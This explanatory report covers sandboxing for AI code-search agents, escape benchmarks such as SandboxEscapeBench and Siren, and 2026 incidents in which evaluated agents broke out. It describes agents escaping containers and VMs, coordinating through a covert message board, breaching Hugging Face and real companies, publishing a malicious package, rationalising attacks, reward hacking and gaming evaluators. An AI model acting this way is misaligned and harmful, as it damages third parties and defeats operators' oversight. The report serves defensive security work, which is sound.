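The model worked alone for hours and abandoned approaches that failed. The company concluded that "an off-the-shelf VM is not enough" for such an agent, and that even a simulated display gives it more to attack. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes this passage in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

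The third escape is weaker evidence against Firecracker, which has no display and far less code than QEMU. The first two apply more widely, because a Firecracker host also runs a Linux kernel and must also wait for updates. The second is a particular problem for operators, who usually consider a host safe once it has every update its distribution offers. The model also had explicit instructions to escape.

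### What the bounties show

Google has run kvmCTF, a bounty programme for KVM, since 2024. Participants control a guest and try to attack the host. Google (2024) offered $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing to any part of the host's memory, $50,000 for reading any part of it and $20,000 for a crash. The top prize is nearly twice the $133,337 that Google had offered for an attack on the Linux kernel alone, which suggests that Google expected escapes from KVM to be harder or more valuable. Google's payment for Januscape was also $250,000.

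The programme accepts only zero-days in KVM and, as Techzine notes, excludes flaws in QEMU. Its results therefore don't cover the device layer or hosts that install updates late, although GPT-5.6-Cyber used both kinds of weakness.

Vercel's programme is closer to a real service because it covers the whole sandbox. The company opened it in August 2026 with a pool of $1 million and, according to SecurityBrief UK, pays up to $50,000 per report. By 3 October, Vercel had confirmed Yibelo's escape. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the reasoning, while Yibelo's team directed the work and checked the model's findings on their own machines.

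Published escapes from virtual machines remain much rarer than flaws in the Linux kernel, and they still earn large payments. But Januscape survived for 16 years and PwnEscape took less than two months of a well-advertised challenge, so the low number of published escapes may only mean that few people have looked for them. Operators who rely on microVMs should expect more escapes and be ready to update hosts quickly.

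### What stronger isolation costs

Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that a Firecracker microVM could start in about 125 milliseconds and added about 3 megabytes of memory (summarised in Lin, 2026, *Paper Notes*). The memory figure covers only the monitor, and the guest's kernel and programs need additional memory.

At that speed, starting a million microVMs, one for each program in a FunSearch-sized run, would take about 35 hours in total. Split across 150 evaluators, that is 14 minutes each, which is little in a search that lasts days. An operator can hide this delay by starting microVMs in advance and discarding each after one use.

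The 125-millisecond start time requires a guest kernel stripped of unneeded features. A kernel that supports older devices takes about 900 milliseconds longer to start, which would raise the total from 35 hours to about 285. Firecracker's original design also processed disk requests one at a time, so it fell far short of the roughly 340,000 small reads per second that the test hardware could handle. This would hardly affect short mathematical functions, but it might considerably slow an agent that repeatedly builds a large software project.

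gVisor's costs fall mainly on system calls. A program that only does arithmetic runs directly on the processor at close to normal speed, but one that opens thousands of small files pays for the Sentry's work on each call. In return, gVisor can take memory from the host and give it back as programs need it, whereas a virtual machine usually reserves its memory in advance.

Published benchmarks are a poor guide to how much a sandbox will slow a particular search. *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), a user report from August 2026, describes a disk test in which gVisor performed five to six times better than an ordinary container. An extra layer should not make a disk faster, so the test may have measured access to data held in memory. Timing the actual evaluator with and without the sandbox would be more useful.

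The choice can also depend on hardware. Firecracker needs access to the processor's virtualization features, which many rented cloud machines don't provide, so Vercel rents whole physical servers. gVisor's default mode works without those features, so an operator can run it inside a rented virtual machine. A program that escapes gVisor then still has to get past the cloud provider's hypervisor.

Graphics processors are the hardest case for both designs. gVisor's source code includes a package that tracks the interface of NVIDIA's kernel driver, because the Sentry has to understand the requests that programs send to the driver. Those requests still reach the real driver in the host's kernel, so a flaw in the driver can still lead to an escape. Firecracker's original design included no graphics device, but a full virtual machine can take control of an entire graphics processor and run the driver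 in the guest, which protects the host's kernel better. Other sandboxes then can't use that processor at the same time, and a search that tests many short programs may leave expensive hardware idle.

### Routes that need no escape

A program can do harm through connections that the operator allowed, even if it never escapes its microVM. Vercel noted when announcing its challenge that an agent doesn't have to escape a virtual machine to do harm if the operator has overlooked one network path.

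Vercel's own service provided an example in October. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers at the security startup AIR found a flaw in the filter that limits which servers a sandbox may contact. Code in the sandbox could exploit how servers handle digital certificates to send data to places the operator had not approved. Neither Firecracker nor the guest's kernel could have prevented this, because the flaw was in the filter.

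Shared services create a similar problem. If sandboxes can reach a package server, a database or a control interface, a program can attack it with ordinary network requests. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 found Docker's control interface open. Running the model in a virtual machine would not have helped as long as the network connection remained. gVisor's documentation warns that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

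Any program that takes over the guest can get the credentials stored inside it, and often a program only needs to read the guest's files. According to SecurityBrief UK, Vercel keeps credentials outside the guest, and its network controls add them to requests as they leave the microVM. A program in the guest then can't steal the credentials, but it can still misuse the access they provide for as long as the sandbox runs, so the account they belong to needs narrow permissions.

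Hardware side channels such as Spectre also remain, because programs in gVisor and virtual machines run on the real processor. Many processors run two threads on each core, and the threads share a cache. gVisor's documentation mentions L1 terminal fault, an attack in which a program in one virtual machine can read data belonging to another on the same core. Operators can reduce this risk by installing processor updates and never running a candidate program on the same core as anything that holds test answers or keys.

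## How good are AI agents at escaping containers in tests?

GPT-5.6-Cyber's escapes from a virtual machine came from a single experiment with one model, so they provide little evidence of how escape ability varies between models or kinds of flaw. SandboxEscapeBench measures both types of variation for containers. Marchand and colleagues built it at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

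### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The benchmark has 18 tasks, each a container setup with a known flaw that the researchers included on purpose. A run goes like this:

1. The test system starts a virtual machine, saves a secret string in a file there and starts a container inside it. The virtual machine plays the part of the host.
2. A message tells the model that it is in a container, that its goal is to escape, and where on the host to find the file. The message does not name the flaw.
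3. The model works through a shell inside the container, usually as administrator. It can contact the host and the internet but has no search tool.
4. The run succeeds only if the model submits the exact string. Otherwise it normally ends when the model has used up its budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The virtual machine also keeps a successful escape away from the researchers' own computers. Each model attempts each task five times.

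A security expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, mainly by how long a professional would need to complete them, and two other experts gave similar ratings. Levels 1 and 2 involve configuration mistakes, such as privileged mode or access to Docker's control interface. Level 3 adds published flaws in runc and the kernel, including the 2019 runc flaw and CVE-2022-0492. Level 4 has two flaws in Kubernetes. Level 5 has two kernel flaws and one in CRI-O, another program that runs containers.

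The table gives the share of runs in which four of the models escaped:

| Level | Tasks | Time for an expert | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
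| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 14% | 0% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 52% | 49% | 64% | 84% |
| Token limit per run | | | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100 million | 100 million |

### The first results

The first round covered nine models. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped in every completed run at levels 1 and 2. Smaller models completed some of the easiest tasks but almost none of the harder ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of its runs and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

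GPT-5 scored 41% at level 3 because it solved three of the seven tasks in nearly every run and never solved the other four. Opus 4.5 solved the same three and failed the same four. Running either model again on those four might not have helped much, but five failures on a task are weak evidence. The researchers calculated that they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%.

The paper's full results for this round show that no model solved a level 4 task, but Opus 4.5 solved one of the level 5 kernel tasks in two of five runs. The paper's text reports no successes at either level, which is not quite right.

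The paper also gives different overall scores for Opus 4.5. In the full results, the model escaped in 44 of 84 completed runs, or 52%. The text gives 49%, which is 44 divided by the 90 planned runs. A later passage gives 56%, which matches the share of tasks that the model solved at least once (10 of 18).

AISI's March 2026 summary, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, adds that every successful breakout used a flaw that was already public. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

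### Mythos Preview and the crashes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, while Opus 4.5 solved 56% of them by the same measure. Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of its runs and Opus 4.5 in 52%. Part of the gain may come from the token limit, which was 40 times higher for the newer models. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same higher limit and neither solved a level 4 task, so the limit alone doesn't explain the result.

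Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs. In all 14, it crashed its own sandbox while trying to exploit a flaw, usually early in the run, and could not continue. Seven of these crashes happened at level 4, which is why its score there is much lower than at level 5. Crashes also accounted for about half to two-thirds of the failures of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in a real deployment it would attract attention and stop the agent. A crash does stop the agent, but whether it attracts attention depends on the deployment. A code search routinely produces broken programs, so an operator may have set it up to restart a dead sandbox and continue. A crash can also do damage. Of the 75 crashes they counted, 18 took down the whole virtual machine, typically after an attack on the kernel. In an ordinary container setup, that machine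 would have been the host, so every other container on it would have gone down too.

### Bigger budgets and hints

The success rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget. If $T$ is the budget and $p$ is the average success rate across the tasks, then

$$p(T) \approx a + b \log_{10} T$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the difficulty of the tasks. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same amount, $b$, to the success rate. Going from 100,000 tokens to 1 million therefore helps about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million, although the second step costs ten times as much.

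The formula can't hold indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. On easy tasks the newer models followed it until they reached 100%. On harder tasks their success rates levelled off below that, but crashes caused much of this, so the models may not have reached the limit of their ability.

The formula also describes an average over very different tasks. On one task, nearly all the successful runs used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the task required a minimum amount of work and was best suited to one long attempt. On another, successful runs ranged from short to long, so several short attempts might work better than a single long one. Many runs cost only about a dollar. If an operator gives an agent a larger budget to write better programs, the agent also has more time to find a way out, so a sandbox that held at the old budget needs testing again at the new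 one.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 which flaw each container had. When the models had fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both a lot, so finding the flaw was the slow part. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 may learn useful things about the container while exploring, and that a hint cuts that short.

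Results from another benchmark suggest that hints can help models a lot when a container's flaw is simple. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* counts an escape only if the model writes a file on the host, and all its published results come from prompts that hint at the technique. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, escaped from five of seven flawed containers, the same number as GPT-5.

This is relevant to loops that feed results back to the model. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include the output of earlier programs, so if one program happens to print something that reveals a weakness, the model may see it in a later prompt and write another program that exploits it.

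### Routes the researchers had not planned

While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four ways models had reached the file without using the intended flaw. Two relied on default logins for the virtual machine. One model guessed a well-known default password, and another used the software's default key, which is public. In the other two cases, the researchers had installed an old kernel for one flaw, but it also contained an easier one, which the model exploited instead.

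The researchers found these routes by reading records of the runs, then closed them. Cutting the connection between the container and the host would have stopped both login attacks, and few candidate programs in a code search need such a connection. The kernel cases are harder to anticipate, because an old kernel can contain many flaws that later versions have fixed. AISI presents the episode as a sign that gaps appear easily even when security-conscious people design the containers, so a hastily built evaluator is unlikely to be more secure.

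In an early case of the same behaviour, the o1 model used an open Docker control interface in 2024. OpenAI found this notable enough to describe in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. SandboxEscapeBench now puts access to Docker's control interface at level 1, and 12 of the 13 models in its full results exploited it in every run.

### What happens when nobody plants a flaw

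SandboxEscapeBench tests what models can do when a container is certain to have a weakness, so it doesn't measure how often real containers have one. The model also had permission to attack, and nobody monitored the runs or tried to stop them. A real operator might notice an attack in progress, or at least its traces.

The test may also understate what models can do, because it used simple agents with no web search and no memory between attempts. Mythos Preview has solved every public task, so the benchmark is now of little use for measuring how far a stronger model exceeds it.

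Two smaller tests include containers without a planted flaw. SandboxBench has one default Docker container, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, failed to escape from it. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company Escape, describes a December 2026 test of newer models. It used 11 containers, nine with a configuration mistake and two without. The company told four Claude models to read a file on the host, without saying what was wrong with each container, and ran 63 attempts with a limit of $2 each.

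Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the first eight flawed containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the smallest model, escaped from five, and it cost more than twice as much to run as Sonnet 5 despite its lower price per token. No model escaped from the two sound containers, a hardened container under runc and the same container under gVisor.

This gives limited support to the case for careful configuration. The $2 limit was small, given that success grows with the budget, and the company made only a handful of attempts on the sound containers. It did not test Anthropic's stronger Mythos models. GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped a fully updated virtual machine after working for hours, which suggests that a longer attempt on a hardened container could also succeed.

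Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a similar result for the company's own sandboxes. A review found that models had used several configuration mistakes but had not broken through the sandbox boundary to reach outside systems. Anthropic now also tells unreleased models to attack its virtual machines so that it can fix the weaknesses they find.

At least one of Anthropic's models has escaped from a sandbox when a simulated user asked it to, in a test described in the Mythos Preview system card. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model wrote a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, reached the internet, emailed the researcher in charge and published details of what it had done. Futurism notes that this was an earlier version of the model with weaker safeguards.

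### Would a model escape without being told to?

A code search doesn't ask its models to escape, so their inclination matters as much as their ability. Inclination can also affect the results of tests meant to measure ability. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its runs on SandboxEscapeBench, against about 50% for the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have reduced its skill as an agent. But it also stopped trying in 92% of the runs it failed, and in almost half of all its runs it wrote something resembling a refusal, often asking for authorisation first. Its low score therefore partly reflects reluctance and doesn't prove that the model couldn't escape.

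Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, so it built a test called Siren to measure this tendency. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test, which gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful, such as a file or a login, just outside. The instructions neither tell the model to leave nor permit it to, and some add pressure, such as a deadline. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists Linux namespaces, Docker, gVisor and virtual machines among Siren's 26 sandboxes.

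Anthropic's Siren test measures how often a model reaches or tries to reach outside its sandbox, and separately how often it uses what it finds there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused outside material in 25.8% of more than 1,700 scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%.

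Faisal also gives results from another Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

These are large improvements, but Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios. This figure is more relevant to the host boundary, because a program that reads a file it shouldn't see has escaped whether or not it uses the contents. It also matters for the score boundary, because an agent that has seen the test answers may use them later, and its operator may not be able to tell.

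The wording of the instructions affected the models more than pressure did. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. An agent told to explore every way of raising a score has a similar instruction.

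Models were also 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when their instructions named its type and listed six simple limits, including one to stop and report if the task needed something more. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on commands lowered the rate to between 0% and 3.7%.

Siren compares models with and without rules, but every sandbox in it has a security hole, so it can't show how rules compare with a sound sandbox. It therefore can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall". According to 杨, Anthropic itself warns that the rules do not replace correct configuration and updates.

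The low rates may also depend on the models knowing that they were being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate set of behavioural audits. Anthropic's analysis found that in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those from Opus 5.5, the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. cheema complains that the company has not estimated how much this changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

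If a model suspects it is being tested, the published escape rates could be too low or too high. They would be too low if the suspicion makes the model behave better than usual. But when Anthropic replayed an earlier incident in a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the suspicion may have made them less careful.

Even an accurate rate would describe the model before the search has selected any programs. If reaching outside the sandbox raises the score, a search will keep the rare program that does it and build on it. Reinforcement learning goes further and makes the model more likely to do it again. A rate of 1% in Siren therefore doesn't imply that only 1% of the programs surviving a long search will have broken the rules or followed them only by luck. The share could be much higher.

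### No comparable test of language-level sandboxes

All these tests concern containers or virtual machines. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, describes two other benchmarks alongside SandboxEscapeBench. RedCode tests whether models will write or run risky code. In its tests, models refused dangerous operating-system actions more often than they refused code with subtle bugs. SandboxEval checks whether a particular test system lets model-written code leak data, change files or use the network. A literature search found no benchmark that measures how often models escape from restricted Python or WebAssembly, although one may exist.

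The closest result is a demonstration by Straiker, a company that sells security tests for AI agents. Straiker used one AI agent to attack another that ran Python with restrictions on dangerous built-in functions, and got past the restrictions. This shows that such an escape is possible, but we can't tell from one case, chosen by the seller, how often an escape would succeed.

The container results still give some reason to doubt restricted Python. Models did best when a weakness was well documented and took few steps to exploit, as is true of many published escapes from Python sandboxes. The results are a poor guide to a small WebAssembly runtime with few host functions, because escaping one would usually require a compiler bug, and no task in SandboxEscapeBench involves one.

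A benchmark would not be hard to build. Old versions of RestrictedPython, smolagents and Wasmtime contain publicly described flaws with known fixes, so researchers could run those versions inside the same kind of virtual machine and compare them with the current ones.

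## How did AI evaluations reach real systems in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nobody had told these agents to escape, so the incidents are evidence of how agents behave without that instruction, which SandboxEscapeBench can't provide.

All the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had instructions to break into something, and the testers had switched off filters that block hacking in the public versions. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a search for mathematical functions would go wrong. But the agents worked much like those in a code search, writing and running code for hours to earn a score.

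### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a known software vulnerability and must build a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, and separate controls governed the network. The agents had no direct internet connection. When they needed to install software, they could contact Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package service that fetched packages from outside and kept copies.

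Artifactory had the internet access that the agents lacked, and it accepted requests from them. Many runs also shared a login, so one agent could read what another had left there.

### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent couldn't open. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the documents, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a data file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload the file. More agents found such notes and added their own. This gave them a message board that required only their shared login, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart.

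By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around then, but both continued.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

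The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July, and the resulting investigation uncovered the administrator access. OpenAI replaced the service with a clean copy, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes the agents had used. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight that night, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. They soon created a new message board by writing messages as folder names, which required only the permissions for installing packages.

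The repairs had closed particular flaws, but untrusted code could still send requests to a complicated service with internet access. The agents that built the new board ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had also trained while the old board and internet route existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication, and thinks this probably made the idea more obvious to the model. Erasing the old board did not undo whatever the model had learned from using it.

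### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls still refused the connection. It eventually got out through a flaw in Artifactory, a permitted service.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because it hosts datasets and might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined logins like these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

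The best independent account comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

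Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that AI agents were responsible, but it could not tell which model they used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI, which still did not know what had happened, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

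On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in Artifactory finally led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents used a published Linux flaw to break out of a container running Artifactory and take control of its host machine. OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

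### Impossible tasks and long runs

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks may have no solution, because a flaw in a program doesn't always allow a useful attack.

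This finding matters for code search because it often works on unsolved problems. When FunSearch looked for a larger cap set, nobody knew whether one existed. Unlike in ExploitGym, a program in such a search can earn a better score by making partial progress, so the model has something legitimate to work on. The search becomes more like ExploitGym when the scores stop improving and the model still has a large budget.

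SandboxEscapeBench had already shown that larger budgets make models better at escaping when told to. In the ExploitGym incident, the more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and join the message board without being told to.

Training can strengthen the tendency. OpenAI searched the records of one training run behind the research model and found that probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common as the run went on. In one example, the task required a social media post to show a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. It received a positive reward because the evaluator checked only the result.

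OpenAI writes that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the calculated flags would have received full marks.

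If METR is right, the score boundary had already failed when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and they carried on because they imagined a check on cheating that didn't exist. A real check might also lead agents to attack outside systems, so an operator who makes an evaluator stricter should expect more attacks on the host boundary.

METR's researchers had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though it had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out deception. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and response from the review. But the central facts about the message board do not rest on the model's analysis alone, since OpenAI's own investigation found the same pattern.

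### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

In each case, the model had to find a flag on a machine belonging to a fictional company. It was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier to get online. They broke into the organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

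The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but it continued the attack. It obtained access to several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so that it was available, and the model used a login taken from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
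- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it realised that the target was real and had no connection with the exercise, and it stopped.

Anthropic was initially somewhat encouraged by the third case, because the newest model had behaved best. But in September it reran the research model from points within the same transcript, and the model continued the attack on most of the new attempts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

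In the reruns, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm when it saw stronger hints that the internet was real, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The instructions falsely told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access. This probably contributed, because a simulated internet was one way to explain what it saw. But when the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the transcript, the copies were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Written limits reduced boundary-crossing in Anthropic's Siren test, but in this case one of the limits described a barrier that did not exist.

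Monitoring did not catch any of these runs at the time, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the July review had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The four incidents covered seven runs.

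Anthropic also tested whether a newer monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A network rule that blocks a connection works regardless of the model's reasoning.

### AISI's intended internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on simulated networks, with 122 runs in all. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools, because it wanted to know what they could do under realistic conditions. It ran them in virtual machines to protect its own systems, and no agent tried to break out.

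In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant.

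On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, much faster than in the other two cases. However, the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI found it through general network monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the agents.

Mistakes in the task instructions also contributed here, leading the agent in some runs to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. They can't be the full explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that AISI's technical report lists five possible factors, including that AISI had never explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

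### Bad models or bad containment?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the models did what the exercise required while holding a false belief encouraged by their instructions. OpenAI's report, published on 26 August, attributes more of its incident to the models' behavior. OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and also admits that its security controls needed strengthening.

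The two companies' positions have since moved closer together. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, writing that it had relied too much on the models' own statements. It now sees two forms of misalignment in the incidents: biased reading of evidence, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. But it still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

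Both explanations can be true, because either better models or better isolation could have prevented much of the harm. There is some evidence that better models could have. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

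Isolation is the better place to start for someone running a code search, because the operator can check that a connection is closed but can't verify a model's disposition in the same way. A rate of 30% would be far too high to rely on. Closing the direct connection is not enough, however, as the OpenAI case shows. Anthropic and AISI had each left a connection open, one by mistake and the other by choice, but OpenAI had closed the direct connection and the agents found another way out.

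METR may add more evidence on this question. Anthropic signed an agreement in September to have METR investigate its four incidents, and AISI also plans to have METR conduct a review.

### Which layer failed

| Case | Agents' internet access | Layer that failed | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only through the package service | The package service, after several missed warnings | An alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended |
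| Anthropic | Open by mistake | The network configuration | A review of old transcripts |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Limits on outside connections, which were too loose | An alert about unusual traffic, three days after the behaviour began |

In all three cases, the agents caused harm through network connections. A stronger language-level sandbox would not have changed the outcome if it had allowed the same connections. WebAssembly's memory checks, for example, do not examine where a permitted web request goes. The evaluations also could not have used a much stricter language, because the agents needed a shell and many ordinary programs to do the work.

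A search for short mathematical functions can avoid these failures by running its programs without a network connection, in either WebAssembly or a container. But when an agent writes the programs, the operator also has to block network access for the agent's own tools.

Agents at OpenAI broke through both the virtual machines and the containers. Stronger isolation might have limited the damage to OpenAI's own systems, but it probably would not have protected Hugging Face, because agents could reach Artifactory from inside their sandboxes. OpenAI now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code.

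The services that processed the agents' files lacked language-level restrictions. One of Hugging Face's servers evaluated text from an uploaded dataset as a Jinja template without using Jinja's sandbox, which let agents run commands. Similarly, Artifactory loaded Ruby objects from a package before checking that they were safe. A sandbox in either service might have blocked one route of attack. At Hugging Face, it would not have protected every secret, because agents had already used a different flaw to read production credentials.

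The same weakness can appear in a code search. An evaluator may run each candidate program in a sound sandbox and then open the program's output with a library that can execute code. The library then runs outside the sandbox on data that the candidate program controls.

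## How do search runs cheat the evaluator without escaping?

A candidate program can also corrupt its score without escaping the sandbox. An early example comes from GenProg, a 2009 system that repairs faulty software by evolution. GenProg makes small changes to a program's code, runs the project's tests on each variant, and breeds the next generation from the variants that pass the most tests. In one set of experiments, a test compared each variant's output with a trusted file containing the correct output. GenProg produced a variant that passed by deleting the trusted file and outputting nothing.

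*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers, describes a GenProg run in which many programs with perfect scores appeared at once after several generations, though all of them were still broken. One variant had deleted the target files, and the test then gave full marks to it and all the others. Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, presented this as a lesson about test frameworks in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013).

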